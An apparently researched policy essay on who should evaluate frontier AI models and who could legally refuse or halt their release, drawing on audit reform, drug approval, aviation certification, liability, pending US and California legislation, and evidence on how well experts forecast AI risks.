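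Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be explained just by more honest firms joining the scheme. But the improvement was incomplete, since auditors' particulate readings still bunched below the limit more than the re-checks did.

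About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

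Honest reports led factories to cut pollution, but the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It seldom imposed its harshest penalties on factories slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities.

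Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had its own effect. The researchers also expected the changes to depend on each other. Without re-checks, for instance, an auditor could take the higher fee and audit as before.

### What carries over to AI

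The strongest lesson for AI is that certification, rotation and the threat of a ban did little while factories still chose and paid their auditors. An AI company that chose and paid its evaluators could adopt all three and have the same problem. The experiment also gives some reason for optimism, because many of the same audit firms became more honest once their incentives changed.

Re-checking is harder to copy for AI models. The engineering colleges could return to the same chimney with the same equipment, so a large gap between their reading and the auditor's was good evidence of a false report. A second team of AI evaluators could re-run a test on the same saved version of a model, but its results might differ even if both teams reported honestly, because models vary from one attempt to the next and a more skilled team may find an ability that the first team missed. Paying evaluators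 for agreeing with the re-check could also discourage them from looking for unusual dangers that the second team was unlikely to find.

Evaluators could preserve the exact model, instructions and records so that a second team could repeat a random sample of tests and check whether the evidence supports the reported results. This would catch invented results and selective reporting better than it would catch a failure to test for the right risks. It would be even less useful for checking judgements, such as whether a company's managers take warnings seriously, because the second team can't observe meetings that have already happened.

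Random assignment also works better with hundreds of similar factories and dozens of interchangeable auditors. There are only a few frontier developers, and an expert in biological weapons can't replace an expert in hacking. An outside body could choose at random from the qualified teams in each field, or pick the best one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings where an auditor needs time to learn about the client. An AI company's internal systems would take that kind of time to learn.

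Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that punished serious violations. An honest AI evaluation may change little if nobody has decided what result is unacceptable. The Belfer Center study also found that governments rarely took binding action on adverse findings. Reforming evaluators alone probably wouldn't improve AI companies' behaviour as much as it improved companies' behaviour in Gujarat.

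### What finance changed after its scandals

An auditor's other business with a client can corrupt the audit. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Accenture also has a commercial relationship with the company it evaluates, though nobody has shown that this has affected its work.

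After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created an oversight body that decides who may audit American public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The Act also restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the financial regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the final law did not require it. Companies still hire and pay their auditors, so the reforms did more to punish bad audits than to reduce the incentive to produce them.

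Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. One study that Duflo and colleagues cite compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as one would expect from the $3 million example.

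In 2008, New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that borrowers would pay upfront. This stopped a borrower from withholding the fee if it disliked a rating, but the borrower could still take its next bond to another agency. The Dodd-Frank financial reform later restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

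### A shared fund for evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period.

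In the earlier example, this would remove the $3 million loss as long as developers had no say in the fund's choices. But the companies could still have influence as a group. Unless a compulsory levy replaced voluntary contributions, a company could stop paying after a harsh report, and an evaluator might go easy on all of them to protect the fund.

The proposed rate also looks low for embedded evaluation. Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $200 million a year. Tens of millions of dollars from each company could pay for a lot of pre-release testing, but probably not for large permanent teams inside every developer.

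A fund wouldn't remove evaluators' other ties to AI companies. Evaluators who used to work at an AI company may still own shares they can't yet sell, and others may hope for a job there. The fund could refuse to assign people who hold shares, and require a waiting period before evaluators join a company they have assessed. But it couldn't force a developer to give access to the evaluators the fund chose. That would take a contract the developer couldn't easily leave, or a law like the one proposed in California, which would assign auditors to companies.

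## Who could be given a binding power to refuse a release?

Letting the state assign auditors might make their reports more honest, but it would not by itself give them the power to stop a release. California's new law on AI auditing gives nobody that power, and several bills before Congress would not either.

Lawmakers could give the power to a public regulator, to state-licensed private auditors or, less directly, to insurers. They could also leave release decisions to the companies and let officials shut a model down in an emergency.

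### A regulator that approves each model

The usual example of public approval is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then in people, usually in three phases. The FDA's own scientists examine the results and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. Without their approval, the company can't sell the drug. A version for frontier AI might work like this:

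1. The developer notifies the regulator that it is training a model above a certain level of capability, and gets permission before its own staff use the model widely.
2. The developer submits its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable.
3. The regulator's staff repeat some of the tests and run their own.
4. The regulator approves the model for particular users and conditions, or refuses and explains why.
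5. The developer reports incidents, and the regulator can withdraw its approval.

A public official would then accept the risk on behalf of the people exposed to it, but would need much better evidence than AI developers can currently produce. In a randomised drug trial, chance decides which patients get the drug, so researchers can attribute a large difference between the groups to the drug. Researchers can't run such a trial to measure how a model affects the number of attacks, because they can't randomly assign which criminals have access to it.

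Rare harms are also harder to rule out for AI. If a drug harms none of 3,000 trial patients, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in 1,000. (This 95% upper limit is the rate p at which (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients.) That rate may be acceptable for a drug that treats a serious disease. But if 100 million people use a model and it gives one in a million of them real help with a serious attack, it has helped 100 attackers. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take a test of about three million randomly chosen users in which none of them got such help.

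A drug also has a defined use. The FDA approves a fixed substance, at a stated dose, for a particular condition, and the patient who takes most of the risk also gets the benefit. A frontier model has no defined set of uses, and its developer can change it every few weeks. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with the model may never have used it themselves. A regulator could approve narrower uses, such as access for 50 organisations that repair software, but approving general public access would mean judging uses that nobody has listed.

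Medicine is still a useful precedent for deciding who should bear the burden of proof. Since 1962, American drug makers have had to show that their products work, so a drug stays off the market if the evidence is unclear. Frontier AI has no equivalent rule, so a company can release a model even when nobody knows whether it could break into a well-defended network.

Critics of the FDA say that this burden of proof causes deaths by delaying good drugs. Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), estimated that the 1962 law cut the flow of new drugs by more than half, although other researchers doubt that the law caused the whole fall. Other critics worry that the agency is too close to industry. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for target dates for its decisions, and these fees now cover more than half of its budget for human drugs.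 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, which suggests that deadlines can rush reviewers. But a drug company can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator, so its fees give it less leverage than an AI company has over an auditor it hires.

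### Delay, China and smaller developers

The FDA aims to finish a standard review within ten months of accepting an application. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra about one month after GPT-6 Astra, so by the time a regulator on the FDA's timetable approved a model, its developer would already have replaced it. Delay can also leave defenders without tools to repair their software. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) notes that companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and UK, or not released them there at all.

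The FDA has a faster procedure for deciding whether a company can start testing a drug in people. The company can generally begin 30 days after it applies, unless the agency objects. An AI regulator could work the same way, with a model going ahead after 30 days unless officials gave written reasons for a hold. An understaffed office then couldn't block a release by failing to answer, but it could let a dangerous model through. The rule would therefore suit modest updates better than a model that might have reached a Critical threshold.

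President Trump regards the AI industry as essential to global competition, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Competition with China does give some reason not to refuse a release. If an American regulator refused a model while a Chinese developer published the weights of a similar one, attackers could use the Chinese model and American companies would lose revenue. But refusing a public release doesn't stop a developer from continuing its research or supplying the model to the government. China also requires many public AI services to register before launch. Competition is therefore a better argument against a long halt in development than against a review of a few weeks.

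Approval could also protect large companies from new rivals. If an application cost $10 million, it would add 0.1% to a $10 billion development budget but 10% to a budget of $100 million. Lawmakers can exempt smaller developers, but they have to choose a criterion. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Companies can check that number easily, but a dangerous model may need less computing as methods improve. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act instead defines a frontier model by what it can do, as the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains. That definition would keep up with technical progress, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies.

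A different objection is that legislators don't yet know enough to write good rules. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. It defends California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, as a way to gather evidence for later policies. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, which benefits from an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management. The objection is still a good reason to keep technical tests out of the statute so a regulator can update them, but a weaker reason to leave the final decision with the company, which faces the same uncertainty.

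### Private auditors with a state licence

A government might struggle to hire enough people who can test frontier models. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government license private regulators instead. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident. The regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving those outcomes, and every AI company would have to hire one. The government would check the results and revoke the licences of regulators that fail.

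Competition could produce better tests, since a private regulator that found a quicker way to detect a danger would attract customers, but a regulator could also attract customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking outcomes, which can work for frequent harms such as fraud but works badly for catastrophes. If a lenient regulator raised the yearly chance of a disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 100, there would still be about a 90% chance that ten years would pass without one, leaving the government no bad outcome to detect. For rare dangers, officials would have to inspect the regulator's methods, so they would still need some of the expertise they had hoped to get from the private sector.

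California passed part of this design into law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates independent verification organizations, which are auditors the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognition and set procedures for suspending or removing a verifier. A verifier can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The company can still choose a different verifier next time.

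The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that nobody has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or deploy a model. The verifiers therefore can't stop a release, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. BSA, a software industry group, objected that the bill gave few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. Under the final law, the agency must consider whether a verifier has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", but the law doesn't define that phrase, so the qualifications will depend largely on the criteria the agency writes.

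Newsom also signed AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News. The registry affects who can audit, but does not give auditors a veto over a model. Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit every year from 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups the Illinois law with California's SB 53 as laws built around published safety frameworks. An annual audit can expose a company that ignores its own framework, but it may take place months before or after a given release.

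Newsom's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November 2026, recommends a much stronger system. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from outside experts Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman. The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency that developers would have to meet throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests, assess models continuously and send unredacted findings to state regulators, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports.

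The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or skill. The report also recommends considering whether officials should assign verifiers instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters. State assignment would remove much of the competition for customers that is central to Hadfield and Clark's proposal, but that competition would probably do more harm than good when there are only a few customers.

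Even under this system, a verifier would have a veto only if the legislature added a rule that a failed assessment blocks the release. The legislature would then also have to decide who hears the company's appeal.

### What happened when Boeing certified its own planes

In aviation, the regulator has long delegated part of its work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

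The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing had planned adequate checks. In 2020 the US House transport committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. It also found cases in which Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had not passed on what they knew. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39% of respondents in this role perceived possible undue pressure.

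The FAA also had a binding power that it didn't use in time. After the first crash, its staff estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the problem. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months later.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each of the employees who act for it, and companies can face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers have to disclose more about safety-critical systems. For some critical features, the FAA can't delegate the checks until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. But in 2024, an expert panel that Congress created under the same law found that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation against the employees who act for the FAA.

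Outside verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's employees, so the crashes are a stronger argument against letting AI companies' own safety teams certify models than against licensing outsiders to do it. But a state that read only its verifiers' conclusions would have the same problem the FAA had with MCAS. Unredacted findings would help California only if the state employed people who could understand them and had time to look for what the verifiers missed.

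### Liability and compulsory insurance

Courts already influence releases by making companies pay for harm. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. Senators have also discussed a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). An advantage of liability is that the company, which knows its model best, has to weigh the possible damage before anyone else has written a test.

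Liability fails when the damage is larger than the company can pay. Suppose a release would earn a company $20 billion but has a 2% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. But if the company has only $500 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $10 billion, so it still gains by releasing the model.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents when the same conduct also risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. The company would then pay for some of the larger risk while it still could. But a judge would have to estimate how close the smaller accident had come to a catastrophe, and that estimate would be open to the same disputes as a decision to release the model.

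Compulsory insurance would turn liability into something closer to a veto. If a company needed insurance before it could release a model, at least one insurer would have to agree to cover it, and an insurer with its own money at stake has a reason to investigate. But insurers have no long record of AI accidents to price from, and they have no financial stake in losses above the policy limit. Nuclear power has the same problem with very large accidents. American law makes reactor operators buy insurance and share further costs across the industry, but it also caps their liability, and the government still licenses each reactor.

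Audits can also affect liability. An early version of SB 813 gave developers a defence against some civil claims if an approved body had certified their systems, according to the law firm Pillsbury. This would have given companies equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide the case, so a careful company can still benefit from one and a victim can argue that the auditor missed something.

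### Shutting a model down in an emergency

The California report recommends letting officials order a halt if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. CalMatters describes the power as a response to companies that refuse to contain a system themselves. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, such as blocking one function instead of the whole model, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate.

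This procedure would have answered some of the complaints about the order against Fable 5, because officials would have had to defend their evidence in court. But it is only a recommendation, and California has no such power today. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority".

The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a government with wide discretion to shut down models could punish companies whose models produce content it dislikes. The paper recommends requiring officials to argue their case before a judge and setting a clear threshold for action. As an example, it cites a draft by Anthropic that defines catastrophic risk as materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The concern about abuse is reasonable because later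 officials may be less scrupulous than the people who wrote the law.

However, a threshold of 50 casualties is clear only after the harm has happened. Before then, officials have to judge how likely the model is to cause it, and they can't determine from Anthropic's numbers whether a 1% chance is enough to refuse a release. A law could state the required probability, but no current test could measure it precisely. Quick review by a judge would probably protect companies better than a more exact definition, because the judge could examine the evidence in each case.

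An order also works only if the company is able to obey it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act has a similar aim but lets the company decide whether to use the switch, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senator Rand Paul blocked it on 16 September, arguing that such a broad requirement could reach search engines and medical software. His objection to the scope is reasonable, but a threshold limiting the requirement to frontier models could fix the problem.

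If lawmakers choose an emergency power instead of approval before release, they would need a separate rule for models with published weights, because no order can recall those weights.

### The bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The act would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license private organisations to assess developers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, developers would have 72 hours to report serious incidents, and a congressional watchdog would check every year whether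 auditors were still independent of the industry.

Other proposals would compel testing without giving the testers a veto. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to submit their most powerful models to an Energy Department testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model, but they would not have to pass the tests. Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government compulsory access to frontier models. The National Security Agency would then share guidance that companies could ignore.

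| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Could anyone outside the company stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | No, audits are voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Law | No, it covers auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Not through the annual audit alone |
| California report | Recommendations | State officials, in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
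| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Stalled in September | The government, subject to challenge in federal court |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Senate bill | Only if the developer refuses to take part in testing |
| Secure AI Act | Senate bill | No |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in September | No, the company controls the switch |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Unveiled in September | Yes, through a general pause until guidelines exist |

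The Senate talks came closest to an ordinary power to refuse a release. Negotiators discussed letting the government block models it considered unsafe and letting companies challenge the decision in federal court. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled before negotiators settled how much power the government would have. That same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which a single senator can prevent. Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

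The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until guidelines are in place, according to Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A pause would prevent dangerous releases without requiring anyone to judge individual models, but it would also hold back safe models, and the concerns about China apply fully to it.

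A federal law could also weaken the states' powers. The Senate negotiators considered stopping states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, and an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One national rule would spare developers from getting permission in several states. But if Congress overrode state laws and required only published reports, California could lose the ability to create its emergency power.

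Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump has said that existing powers are adequate. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A binding federal power to refuse releases would therefore need either Trump's consent or the support of dozens of Republicans.

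## What expertise does the decision need, and how reliable are experts?

Any outside decision-maker, whether a commerce secretary, a judge or a licensed auditor, would need specialists from more than one profession to explain the evidence about a model.

| Expertise | A question it can help answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Did the test bring out everything the model can do? | Would anyone use that ability to cause harm? |
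| Biology or cyber security | Which step of an attack is hardest, and does the model help with it? | How will the next version of the model behave? |
| Safety engineering | Could one fault defeat several safeguards at once? | How many people will try to get past them? |
| Social science | How do criminals choose their methods, and do staff act on alarms? | What is the model technically able to do? |
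| Law | Who may decide, and who pays for the harm? | How likely is the harm? |
| Ethics | What trade-offs does a standard imply? | Which trade-offs will the people affected accept? |

Machine-learning researchers and specialists in the area where a model might cause harm produce and interpret most of the evidence. Lawyers and ethicists are more useful for setting the safety standard. Safety engineers, who often come from fields such as nuclear power, study how whole systems fail. For example, suppose a developer has two filters that each miss one dangerous request in ten. If the filters fail independently, one dangerous request in 100 gets past both. If the same trick fools both, one in ten still gets through. Testing each filter separately would not show which is the case.

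### Why knowing the model isn't enough

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the yearly damage from one kind of cyberattack into four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

A test of a model's hacking ability helps to estimate how often attacks that use it will succeed, but someone who studies criminals is better placed to estimate how many will take up the new method. The expected damage depends on both. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 4%, the damage doubles to $40 million. If the model also makes the attack easy enough to attract another 400 groups, the damage rises to $200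 million.

Even an attack's success rate depends on more than the model. An attacker usually has to complete several steps. If three steps each have a 90% chance of success and the fourth has a 10% chance, the whole attack succeeds about 7% of the time. A model that makes the three easy steps certain raises this only to 10%, while one that raises the hard step to 50% brings it to 36%. A machine-learning researcher might be more impressed by the first model because it does well on three tests out of four, but a security specialist would know that the fourth step had been holding attackers back.

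### How well experts predict

The best-known study of expert forecasting is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who followed experts on politics and economics for almost 20 years. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that participants rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election. About 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions, according to Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*. (WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000, probably because each prediction covered three outcomes.)

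The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Neither qualifications nor access to classified information explained why some experts did better than others. The better forecasters drew on many sources, were comfortable with uncertainty, and were less confident than the worse ones, who applied one big idea to everything.

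The experts in Tetlock's study made political predictions alone, which Gardner and Tetlock call "hardly the ideal forecasting method". Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the economist Bryan Caplan also thinks the study is harder on experts than they deserve. A biologist explaining what a pathogen does is more reliable than a political scientist predicting a revolution. But a deployment decision also requires predictions about what people will do, and Tetlock's results are a reason to be wary of confident ones.

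Experts can learn to make good predictions if they get feedback. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals because they make explicit predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who estimates a 0.3% yearly risk of a deliberate or accidental epidemic gets almost no feedback, because a decade without one would be likely even if the true risk were several times higher.

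### Too slow on AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were domain experts and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the first 38 questions with known answers. Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or continued the current trend.

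Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On average, experts had given a 24.6% chance to the progress that occurred on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters had given it 9.7%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

Later panels made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment, that score meant solving only five of 15 problems, so it does not show that progress was five years ahead of schedule.

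In April and May 2026, surveyed experts forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median forecast was about 3 hours and 24 minutes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview was already 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. A regulator that used such forecasts to decide when to prepare for a dangerous capability would risk preparing too late.

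### Too high on help for novices

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants underestimated the pace of AI progress in biology too. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

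Answering a virologist's questions is different from helping a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models help beginners, in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 participants worked with ordinary internet access. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants got goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for the experiments.

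The main measure was whether participants completed three tasks that together model the essential steps in making a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

The forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, let readers compare this result with what people had expected. The 77 forecasters were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The trial's planners had also made assumptions about success rates to decide how many participants to recruit.

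| Source | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their estimates were furthest from the result. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

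The trial is also weak evidence that AI gave no help. Because so few people succeeded, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), though that difference could also be due to chance. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the trial cannot establish how much current ones help.

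During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

Together, the two studies suggest that experts underestimated how soon models would pass a difficult virology test and overestimated how much models would help novices in practice. A decision-maker therefore can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that experts always understate or always overstate the danger.

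Using such forecasts to set thresholds in advance is also a problem. Experts in the first study said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on the test. Forecasters in the second study gave their estimates after AI had done so, yet their median was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the panels were different and the second study also counted epidemics that caused $1 trillion in damage. But the test may have seemed less alarming once a model had passed it. A rule that used the test to trigger a halt would have assumed an increase in risk that the later forecasters did not seem to accept.

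After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimates of epidemic risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change seems reasonable, because a trial with nine successes is weak evidence.

### Getting better estimates from a group

Structured elicitation is a way of collecting and combining experts' estimates without letting the most senior or talkative person dominate. America's nuclear regulator uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants. One version, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies to AI, has four steps:

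1. **Investigate:** each expert studies the same evidence and separately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. **Discuss:** the experts compare their reasoning, clear up misunderstandings and examine their disagreements.
3. **Estimate:** each expert separately makes a second estimate, which can be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate:** the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, so the group doesn't have to agree.

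The separate first estimates matter because people who hear a colleague's number tend to move towards it. Combining the answers can also help, since the group's median in the 2022 forecasting study was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual.

Some methods also give more weight to experts who perform well, an approach that Roger Cooke formalised in 1991, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026). The organisers ask calibration questions whose answers they know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert might give a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. If only four of an expert's ten ranges contain the answer, the expert is almost certainly overconfident and gets less weight. The method also rewards precision, so an expert can't get a high score just by giving enormous ranges. Calibration questions need to resemble the real one, because someone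 who is good at predicting test scores may be bad at predicting attacks, and such questions are hard to find for AI.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which the research group SaferAI tried structured elicitation on cyberattacks. Experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with help from models of different abilities. Their average estimates rose from a baseline of 25% without AI to 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest test tasks.

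The pilot found "large divergence in opinion between experts", partly because they understood the question differently. The organisers excluded two experts' answers after discovering that both had misread the question. An ordinary committee could mistake such a misunderstanding for a real disagreement about risk.

In SaferAI's larger study, Murray and colleagues asked nine experts to estimate the factors in a ransomware attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do, than about the chance of completing each step. They also disagreed more about the effects of more capable models, so the estimates were least precise for the models whose release would be hardest to decide on. Murray and colleagues gave every expert equal weight and advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

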